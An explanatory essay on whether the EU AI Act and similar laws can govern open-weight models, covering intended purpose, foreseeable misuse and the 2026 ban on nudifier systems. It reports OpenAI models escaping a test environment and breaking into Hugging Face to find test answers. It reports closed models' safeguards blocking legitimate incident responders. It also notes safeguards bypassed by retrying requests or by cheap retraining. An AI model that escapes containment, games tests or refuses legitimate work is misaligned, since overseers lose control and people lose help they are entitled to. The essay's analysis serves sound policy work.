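# Whether the EU AI Act and similar laws can govern openly released AI models whose users' intentions are unknown

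## What nobody knows when a model is openly released

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to input. Anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and pass it on without asking the developer. The main European law on such models is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It draws on product safety law, which usually starts from what a product is for. The maker of a lawnmower knows that people will cut grass with it, and can test it for that. A model that writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters has no single use. On the day of release, neither its developer nor any regulator can know what the people who download it intend to do with it. "Intent unknowability" is a convenient label for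 this, though not an established legal term.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Most people use AI through a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests over the internet. Because all requests go to the provider, it can record them, screen them for signs of misuse with a second program, and suspend customers. It can also replace the model overnight with a corrected version, or withdraw it.

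After an open release, the developer cannot see users' requests, because the model runs on other people's machines, and it has no accounts to suspend. It can remove its own download page, but not the copies that others have already made. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

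Developers can build one safeguard into the weights themselves by training a model to refuse harmful requests, and it will still refuse some of them on a stranger's computer. But anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals cheaply through further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, declined some of the hacking tasks set by AISI's testers, they got it to comply without retraining it, by asking again a few times. Özcan and colleagues note that people can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for a harmless purpose and don't check what else has changed.

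Users can benefit when developers don't see their requests. A hospital may run a model on its own machines because nobody outside sees what it asks. AISI counts this privacy among the benefits of open models, along with the freedom to adapt them, the safety research that needs access to weights, and the assurance that no provider will change or retire a model on which a business depends. A rule that let developers see every request again would take much of this away.

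Many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters a good deal to scientists but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and retrain it.

A model that is free to download may still be too expensive for some people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can use it in practice). To run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, a user needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. But a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer, and people who cannot buy the chips can rent them by the hour. Cost therefore slows the spread of the largest models but does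 little to stop anyone with a motive and a modest budget.

### The people in the chain

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at writing and analysing code. The developer knows what data it used and what its own tests found, and until publication it controls the model, including whether to publish it. Afterwards it may know how often people have downloaded the files, but it learns how the model is used only from the news and from users who choose to write in.

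A security company retrains the model on records of past software flaws. This makes the company a modifier. It knows what it changed and why, but perhaps very little about the original training, and it controls only its own version.

A "host" can be either a repository or a cloud company. A repository such as Hugging Face stores model files and offers them for download. It can see which accounts upload and download a model, and it can remove a model's page, but it can't see what happens on the downloader's machine. A cloud company that runs the model for paying customers can inspect requests and cut people off, much as a closed provider can. But it has this power only over its own customers, and anyone it turns away can take the same weights elsewhere.

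The system builder comes next and turns the model into a product, such as a tool that scans a company's software for weaknesses. The builder writes the standing instructions, adds or omits filters, and decides what the model can do (whether it can only read code, for example, or also run programs). A bank then buys the tool and becomes the deployer. The bank knows its staff and the job it has given them, and it can discipline anyone who abuses the tool. The end user, last in the chain, is the bank employee who uses the tool, and only that employee knows what he or she intends.

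One person can also fill every role in the chain. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on a home computer is host, builder and end user at once, and nobody else sees their requests. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist doing this is not a deployer. Open release may also make the most difference to individuals and small groups. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing platform, observed in a submission to the US government that states can train powerful models themselves, whereas individuals and smaller groups may not be able to.

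### How close open models are to closed ones

All this matters more because open models are capable. At the end of 2026 they are only months behind the best closed models, though the estimated gap depends on who measures it and what they measure.

For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. By this count, on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are minimums, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on a related index, ahead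 of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close before.

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure probably deserves more weight.

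For hacking, where the worry about misuse is most immediate, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release but still fell well short of the best closed American models. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Even on the slower estimates, a dangerous ability that first appears in a supervised service will probably be freely available within a year, which is a short time in which to legislate.

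### Intent, use and control

People who argue about open models tend to treat three problems as one: not knowing what a given user intends, not knowing how people will use the model overall, and not being able to control that use.

It is much easier to find out how a population uses a model than what one person intends to do with it. An insurer cannot say which driver will crash next year but has a fair idea of how many will. Similarly, one could expect that some people would use image generators to make sexual images of others without knowing which people would. Solaiman and colleagues describe applications built on these models with which users, including minors, have made such images. Researchers can study downloads, incidents and court cases. Open release leaves them with less evidence, because nobody holds a complete record of requests, but plenty remains.

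Knowing what a user intends is different from being able to stop them. A closed provider can cut off a customer without knowing why the customer wants something. The developer of an open model may read a hacker's full confession in the newspaper and still be unable to do anything about the copy on the hacker's computer.

Knowing that a user means well would not rule out harm, because much harm involves no bad intent. GitHub distinguished malicious use, such as fraud and hacking, from reckless use, such as trusting a biased system to make decisions about people.

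Intent is hardest to infer when attackers and defenders do the same work. Browser makers often publish the corrected code for a security flaw before the fix reaches users' machines. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what the flaw was, and may then be able to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open successor to GLM-5.2, had used unshipped Firefox fixes in this way to produce working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

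Suppose two people give this model the same repair and the same instruction. One is a security tester whom a bank has hired to find out whether its computers are exposed, and the other is a criminal who wants to break into those computers. The model gives both of them the same exploit. Only the tester has the bank's permission to attack, but the request doesn't show this, and the criminal can falsely claim to have permission.

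If both run the model on their own machines, nobody sees either request. If they use a closed service instead, the provider sees their requests along with a name, a payment card, weeks of earlier requests and perhaps a copy of the tester's contract, if it asks for one. This helps the provider guess what each user intends, but the guess can still be wrong, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

That month Hugging Face found that an AI agent, a model working through a long task by itself, had broken into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken in to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's security staff tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company complained that those safeguards "cannot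 distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in The Stack). The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 logs.

The model that helped the defenders would have helped an attacker just as readily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The closed services turned away a legitimate user while the open model helped anyone who asked, and neither result depended on what the user intended.

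Providers of closed models also have trouble knowing what their users intend, though the problem is milder for them. Open release differs because the provider loses control of the model and most of the evidence it would otherwise collect.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can use these facts to argue against placing any legal duty on the developer of an open model.

1. The risk that a model poses depends on how people use it.
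2. How people use it depends on what they intend.
3. The developer cannot know what they intend.
4. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control what they do.
5. Therefore any duty on the developer is either arbitrary or amounts to a ban on open release.

A duty is arbitrary if it holds developers responsible for a stranger's decision that they could neither foresee nor prevent. If the law requires developers to prevent misuse, the only sure way to comply is to keep the weights private, so the requirement amounts to a ban on open release.

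In its March 2024 submission, GitHub argued that risk depends partly on the context of deployment and the user's intent, and that developers "cannot fully determine" how a model is used after release. These are most of the sceptic's premises, but GitHub stopped short of the sceptic's conclusion, even though it has an interest in the matter because its business depends on shared code. It asked regulators to focus on finished systems rather than models. It also found that the evidence of added risk did not yet justify government restrictions on open release, though no open model at the time could do what GLM 5.3 has since done to Firefox.

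The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a duty is fair only if the person who bears it knows the user's intent or can control the use. Someone could accept all four premises and reject that assumption.

Lawmakers can use several concepts in place of known intent, and each challenges a particular premise. A rule based on capability challenges premise 1 because it treats what a model can do as a source of risk before anyone has used it. Intended purpose, which in the AI Act means the use the provider intends for a system, challenges premise 2 because the provider's stated aim, not the user's private one, decides which duties apply. Reasonably foreseeable misuse undermines premise 3 because a provider can know how people ordinarily behave without knowing what any one of them wants. Developers use licence terms to try to get round premise 4 by keeping through contract the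 control they have given up in practice. An order to recall a model would test the same premise directly.

The remaining concepts are ways to dispute the conclusion without challenging the premises. A duty of care before release binds the developer while it alone has the weights. Duties on modifiers, hosts and deployers fall on people who know or control more than the developer does, and some commentators would go further and regulate only use. Under a system of official permission, an authority would decide whether to permit each model, which need not be arbitrary or amount to a general ban. Fines and compensation require payment for harm after it has happened, whether or not anyone could still have prevented it.

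### A map of the AI Act

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. Systems are usable products, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and the Act grades them mostly by use. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Article 2 covers providers of both systems and models, wherever they are established, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The European Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the EU market. The Act therefore applies, at least on paper, to a laboratory in Beijing or Seattle that offers Europeans its model's weights for download.

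In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states were behind in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. It also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and most of the examples come from the overview in the Commission's *AI Act*.

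| Part of the Act | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Eight practices, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of images for face-recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited practices added in 2026 | Systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content; further duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
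| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, by area of use | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Safety components of products, for example in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

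Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. Providers of general-purpose models are exempt from only some of their duties. If the licence is genuinely free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, they do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These three exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

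In December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for new general-purpose models all apply. The high-risk rules, the longest part of the Act, are still at least a year off. Whether they cover a system depends largely on the purpose its provider intends for it.

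## Intended purpose, and why a general-purpose model has none

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider specifies that use, including its context and conditions, in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The user's intentions are not part of the definition. The concept therefore seems to avoid the problem of unknown intentions, because a regulator can read the provider's documents instead of guessing what users want.

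In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) traces the idea of an intended purpose to EU product safety law. The EU's rules on medical devices use a very similar definition. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a machine that records electrical signals from the brain was a medical device, although its maker, BioSemi, said it was not for medical use. The court held that such a machine is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if a doctor could use it for one.

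Regulating a product by its intended purpose works well when the product has one job, because an inspector can check it against its manual. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to write a manual covering everything people might ask the model to do.

### How purpose makes a system high-risk

The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and national market surveillance authorities can check the result. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the order of the classification questions. For a program that ranks job applicants, the questions are roughly as follows.

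1. Is it an AI system? The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A program that has learned to score CVs does this.
2. What is its intended purpose? The provider's own materials supply the answer, which here is ranking applicants.
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment? A ranking program is not.
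4. Does its purpose include a use listed in Annex III? The annex covers eight areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and within each area only the uses that it names. Evaluating job candidates is one of them.
5. Does an exception in Article 6(3) apply? A system can escape if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for a human assessment. But no system that profiles people can use these exceptions, and scoring individuals on their suitability for a job is profiling. The program is therefore high-risk.

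Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a provider's system from being classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), ranking tools remain high-risk even when recruiters can override the scores, because human review doesn't change the tool's purpose. A provider that qualifies for an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

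For the uses listed in Annex III, the provider's intended purpose nearly always determines whether a system is high-risk. Intended purpose is not always decisive for software in regulated products. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that such software can count as a safety component whatever its provider intended, if its failure could endanger people. The Commission's examples include software that operates lift doors.

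### How the Act acquired a chapter on models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act graded AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this design to a Commission White Paper of February 2020, which judged risk by an application's sector and intended use. They argue that policymakers were thinking of statistical software such as COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS was mainly a regression on a few variables, and people worried most about bias in its data. Classifying such software by its intended purpose made sense because it had only one.

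Four months after the White Paper, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose. Ten months later the Commission published its proposal, which still relied on a system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices had determined the law's structure before anyone looked at the new technology. In their account, European policymakers noticed that the proposal left a gap for such models only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

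The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's launch. The position already covered general-purpose AI systems. The Council wanted to apply a version of the high-risk requirements to systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, but it would have exempted any provider that, in good faith, excluded all such uses in its instructions. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued the same year that developers of general-purpose systems and the companies building on them should share the duties, each taking those it was best placed to meet. The developer knows the training data and the company building on the system knows the customers, so neither can meet all the duties alone.

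In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", a term for large models that others adapt. Boine and Rolnick objected that this version of the text was "entirely built around end uses and intended purposes", so adding general-purpose AI at such a late stage meant forcing it into a structure that didn't suit it.

The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the duties in it do not depend on purpose. This answers much of Boine and Rolnick's objection for models. A developer that publishes only weights has duties under that chapter and no intended purpose to declare. But a chatbot or an all-round office assistant is a system, and the Act still classifies systems by purpose, so the poor fit they described remains for general-purpose products built on these models.

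### Who answers for a new purpose

Model weights can't be used without software to run them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the company that supplies a model is normally the model's provider, while the company that builds it into a system is the provider of that system. A business that builds a product from downloaded open weights is therefore responsible for the product's purpose from the start.

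Article 25 deals with people who take over a system that somebody else has already put on the market. Under the wording in *Article 25*, they become the provider of a high-risk system in any of three circumstances:

- they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- they substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk;
- they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

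The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider information and help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Responsibility thus passes to whoever chose the dangerous purpose. That seems right, since this is the one party certain to know what the purpose is. (A different test, which turns on how much someone changes the model, decides when a modifier becomes the provider of the model itself.)

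Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) as "surprisingly limited". High-risk systems do not qualify, so the exemption mainly removes duties from systems that already had few.

The Act gives some extra leeway to high-risk systems that nobody supplies commercially. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, notes that a high-risk open-source system comes under the Act only if someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market requires commercial activity, but the system can be free. A student who posts the code of an exam-marking program as a hobby may have no duties under the Act, while a company that supplies the same code to schools would have all the duties of a provider.

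### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a language model under a genuinely open licence, and the model is not capable enough to count as a systemic risk. A small software company builds a writing aid on it and releases the aid under an open-source licence too.

The developer must have a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, however the model is used. The company has few duties, because helping people write is not on the high-risk list, but it may still have a transparency duty. If the aid drafts whole letters, the company must ensure that the output is marked as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. An aid that only corrects spelling and grammar would probably fall under an exception for standard editing. An office worker who uses the aid to polish a memo has no significant duties.

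If an employer installs the same writing aid and uses it to rank two hundred job applicants by their CVs, it gives the system a new, high-risk purpose, and Article 25 makes the employer the system's provider. From 2 December 2027 the employer will need risk management, data governance and human oversight, among other things, and will not be exempt because of the open-source licence. The model developer's obligations do not change. The software company may also have to give the employer information and help, if it never clearly ruled out turning the aid into a high-risk system. If a vendor had built a ranking tool on the weights and sold it to the employer, the vendor would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer.

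The employer may not realise any of this. Bertuzzi describes a company where one employee breaches the terms of use of Microsoft's Copilot by using it to screen CVs, and asks whether that alone could make the company a provider. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told him that the provisions could be a "massive time bomb". A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much one employee's conduct counts.

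Enforcement would depend heavily on the applicants. In Bertuzzi's example, a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how the employer reached its decision, and discovers that it used AI. With a closed service, the provider's logs might also show what happened. If the employer runs an open model on its own computers, outsiders may find out only through an applicant's request or a whistleblower.

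Finally, a man downloads the writing aid at home and has it compose a hundred abusive messages to a former colleague. Article 2(10), as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts private users like him from the duties of deployers. Article 25 doesn't apply to him either. He has changed the system's purpose, but harassment is not among the uses in Annex III, so the system has not become high-risk. The developer and the software company have the same duties as when people were using the aid for memos. For his victim, the relevant law is national law, under which he may be committing a crime.

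The harasser's purpose would not count as high-risk even if a regulator knew it, because Annex III mostly lists things that institutions do, such as hiring, lending and police investigations. It does not list fraud, hacking or stalking. The Act addresses private abuse by other means, such as its provisions on foreseeable misuse and the new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

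### Choosing a purpose to suit the law

A provider that defines its system's intended purpose can choose a definition that keeps its legal duties light. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its aim. A firm might try to stay outside the AI Act altogether, qualify for one of its exemptions (including those for open source), or qualify for a category with lighter duties. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs, so firms have a considerable incentive to try.

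In one of their precedents, a declared purpose changed the legal category of killing whales without changing the outcome. International whaling rules exempted scientific research, and Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 whales a year for what it called research.

Yew and colleagues relied largely on precedents from other fields because the AI Act was too new for much direct evidence of avoidance. Bertuzzi provides a little, reporting that by January 2025 some providers of general-purpose systems already prohibited high-risk uses in their licence terms. This is not necessarily avoidance, since a company is entitled to forbid customers from using its chatbot to choose employees, and applicants may be better off for it. It looks much more like avoidance if the company's sales staff demonstrate the forbidden use to personnel departments.

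When a system is released openly, a regulator would have little evidence for judging whether its publisher is sincere in excluding a use, such as recruitment, in the terms. A closed provider that excludes recruitment either turns away paying customers or keeps serving them and risks leaving evidence in its own records. The publisher of an open system loses almost nothing by excluding recruitment, since employers can download the system anyway, and the publisher has no records to show whether anyone obeyed.

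### Systems offered for every purpose

For a long time nobody knew whether offering a product for every use meant offering it for high-risk uses. Bertuzzi concluded in January 2025 that it could be argued either way. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance thought providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing one. On that view, most of the responsibility would shift to the user. Regulators could reply that the Act sets out how authorities should deal with general-purpose systems that can serve at least one high-risk purpose, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to exempt their providers.

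In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission mostly sided against the providers. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. This applies especially to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same across all the materials.

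In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper, another law firm, interprets this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm thinks avoiding that classification may be hard, since many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The Commission's reading stretches the concept. Intended purpose was supposed to be what the provider specified, but when the provider specifies nothing, the Commission's draft bases it on what the system can do and what people will foreseeably do with it. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission accepts that ability alone is not enough, since a program for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory assess a self-employed bidder. A provider might therefore argue that it specified no high-risk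 use and that the Commission cannot specify one for it. This argument seems weak if the provider's website promises help with any task, since that includes ranking applicants. It is stronger if the provider only published the system with a two-line description.

The courts may have to decide, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were also still a draft at the end of July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Commission had taken comments on them until 23 July, and had by then adopted the final version of its separate guidelines on transparency.

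The draft gives developers of open models an odd incentive to publish only the weights. It concerns systems, so a developer that publishes weights alone is unaffected, however broadly it describes them. If the developer adds a ready-made chat program and offers the package commercially as an assistant for everything, it may become the provider of a high-risk system and lose the exemption in Article 2(12). The simplest way to avoid this is to let other people write the chat program, but that would not reduce the risk, and people who probably know less about the model would build the finished product.

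### Where purpose still works

Intended purpose still works well when a company has to choose a purpose to sell its product. A vendor of applicant-ranking software has to tell personnel departments what the software is for, so it can hardly hide that purpose from the authorities. It also cannot easily avoid its duties by splitting the product into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission's draft would treat parts that jointly shape a hiring decision as one system. If the vendor misclassifies the product to avoid those duties, the authorities can order it to comply and fine it.

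Customers also have reason to care what purpose a provider declares, because an employer that uses the system for something else may take on the provider's duties. Savova told Bertuzzi that the most advanced adopters of AI already examine acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences.

In these cases it hardly matters whether the underlying model is open. The model's developer didn't know in 2026 that somebody would use its weights to rank applicants in 2028, but the vendor knows and has the duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers on principles that include control and foreseeability. A vendor that has chosen a purpose meets both criteria, because it controls the design of its product and can foresee what buyers will do with it.

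Products are becoming more general too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. An agent that reads files, searches the web and sends email can also rank job applicants if someone asks it to, even if no vendor ever built or sold a ranking tool. The purpose then appears only in the user's prompt, which may never leave the user's own machine if the model is open.

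## Reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent

The man who used a writing aid to send abusive messages did something its provider never intended, so the rules on intended purpose did not help his victim. But the provider could still have expected somebody to do it. Article 3(13) of the AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

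Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a familiar idea in product safety. A manufacturer of folding chairs knows that some customers will stand on them to change a light bulb. It can't tell which customers will, but it doesn't need to, because it can make every chair strong enough to stand on or print a warning on the seat. Misuse in this sense can result from haste or misunderstanding as well as malice.

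The test for reasonably foreseeable misuse is objective and depends on what a competent provider would have expected, given past incidents, complaints, its own testing and the way people use similar products. An authority doesn't have to prove that the provider actually foresaw the misuse, and failing to think of it is no defence.

There is plenty of evidence that people use AI to make sexual images without consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the most popular "nudifier" websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it,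 but found manipulated images still online for only eight. A company that publishes an image editor can therefore foresee this misuse, even if it knows nothing about its users.

The definition doesn't impose a duty by itself. Most of the duties that refer to it are in the rules on high-risk systems, which will require providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Those rules mostly cover systems with a high-risk purpose, so they would not apply to the harasser's writing aid.

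The concept is also very broad. The publisher of almost any language model can foresee that someone will use it to write abusive letters, just as a maker of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings. If providers had to answer for every foreseeable misuse, nobody could sell a general-purpose product. A workable rule has to specify which misuse it covers, how easy that misuse must be for the rule to apply, and how much the provider must do to prevent it.

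### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The Act's eight original prohibitions already raised this problem. A provider might sell a chatbot for office work, and a customer might use it to manipulate pensioners. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on those prohibitions. According to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, the guidelines treat providers and deployers separately.

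The Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose system to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against prohibited uses it can reasonably foresee, as far as those safeguards are feasible and proportionate for the system. The provider should also forbid prohibited uses in its terms and tell deployers how to avoid them.

Many safeguards are not feasible for an openly released system, since the developer can't look for manipulation on other people's computers. The guidelines also had a rather weak legal basis, because the original prohibitions do not mention safeguards, and a provider could have argued that omitting them broke no rule. The ban that lawmakers added in 2026 puts the requirement for safeguards into the Act itself, for two kinds of output.

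### How the 2026 ban works

In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing functions, and users of the social network X made and shared large numbers of sexual deepfakes of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the scandal as a test of the EU's existing laws. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, published a month earlier, did not ban systems that make such images. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Council and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December.

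Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the wording. Article 5(1)(ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1a) then limits both bans by setting conditions:

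- A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.
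- A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

Two of the ban's conditions depend on intent, and both concern someone who has a definite purpose. The provider of a nudifier app knows what the app is for, and its advertising usually shows this. The deployer knows why it typed a request. The other condition matters most for general-purpose tools and does not depend on anyone's intent. An authority can assess it by installing the system, typing a request, looking at the result and checking what safeguards there are.

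The ban does not require providers to find out what a particular user wants, or users to inspect the provider's work. The European Union explains in recital 12 of its amending regulation (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that a deployer may use a badly protected system for lawful purposes, and that generating such images by accident does not breach the ban. The sceptic's third premise, that the developer can't know what users intend, is therefore true but irrelevant to this ban.

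Because the result must be "reproducible", a provider does not break the ban if its system produces a nude once in ten thousand innocent requests and nobody can make it happen again. The Act does not specify how often the result must recur. Image generators work partly at random and users can retry a failed request, so a system that produces a nude one time in twenty when asked might well fall under the ban.

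Recital 12 also lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers may still develop the technical ability to make images. Cartoons, medical uses and virtual fitting rooms that reveal no intimate parts remain lawful.

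It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who makes these images at home. Alexandersson (2026) writes in a Swedish commentary, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, that it covers private individuals, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But Article 5(1a) prohibits use only where "the deployer" has the forbidden purpose. A teenager at home who undresses a classmate in a photo is a private user, like the harasser, and so probably not a deployer.

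The classmate would then have to rely on other law. Recitals 15 and 16 do not affect criminal law or claims for privacy and dignity. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only where the offender makes them publicly accessible. So the AI Act may not cover the one person who certainly has the forbidden intent, and the ban will depend mostly on what it can require of providers.

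### Whether published weights are a system

Article 5 bans systems, and an open release may consist only of a model. Under recital 97 of the original Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, so a file of weights by itself is probably not one. Alexandersson reaches a similar conclusion. Someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished system for making the banned material may break the ban, but it is not obvious that someone who distributes weights does.

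However, recital 12 counts data cleaning and refusal training as safeguards, and developers do both while making the model. The recital also mentions open-source releases when it discusses how providers should correct misuse, so lawmakers clearly expected the ban to cover some open releases.

However, an open release can be a system. Many developers publish their weights with a program that lets users type requests and upload pictures. The recital makes sense if it refers to these packages. Releases that fall between bare weights and these packages are harder to classify, such as weights with a dozen lines of sample code that show a programmer how to run them.

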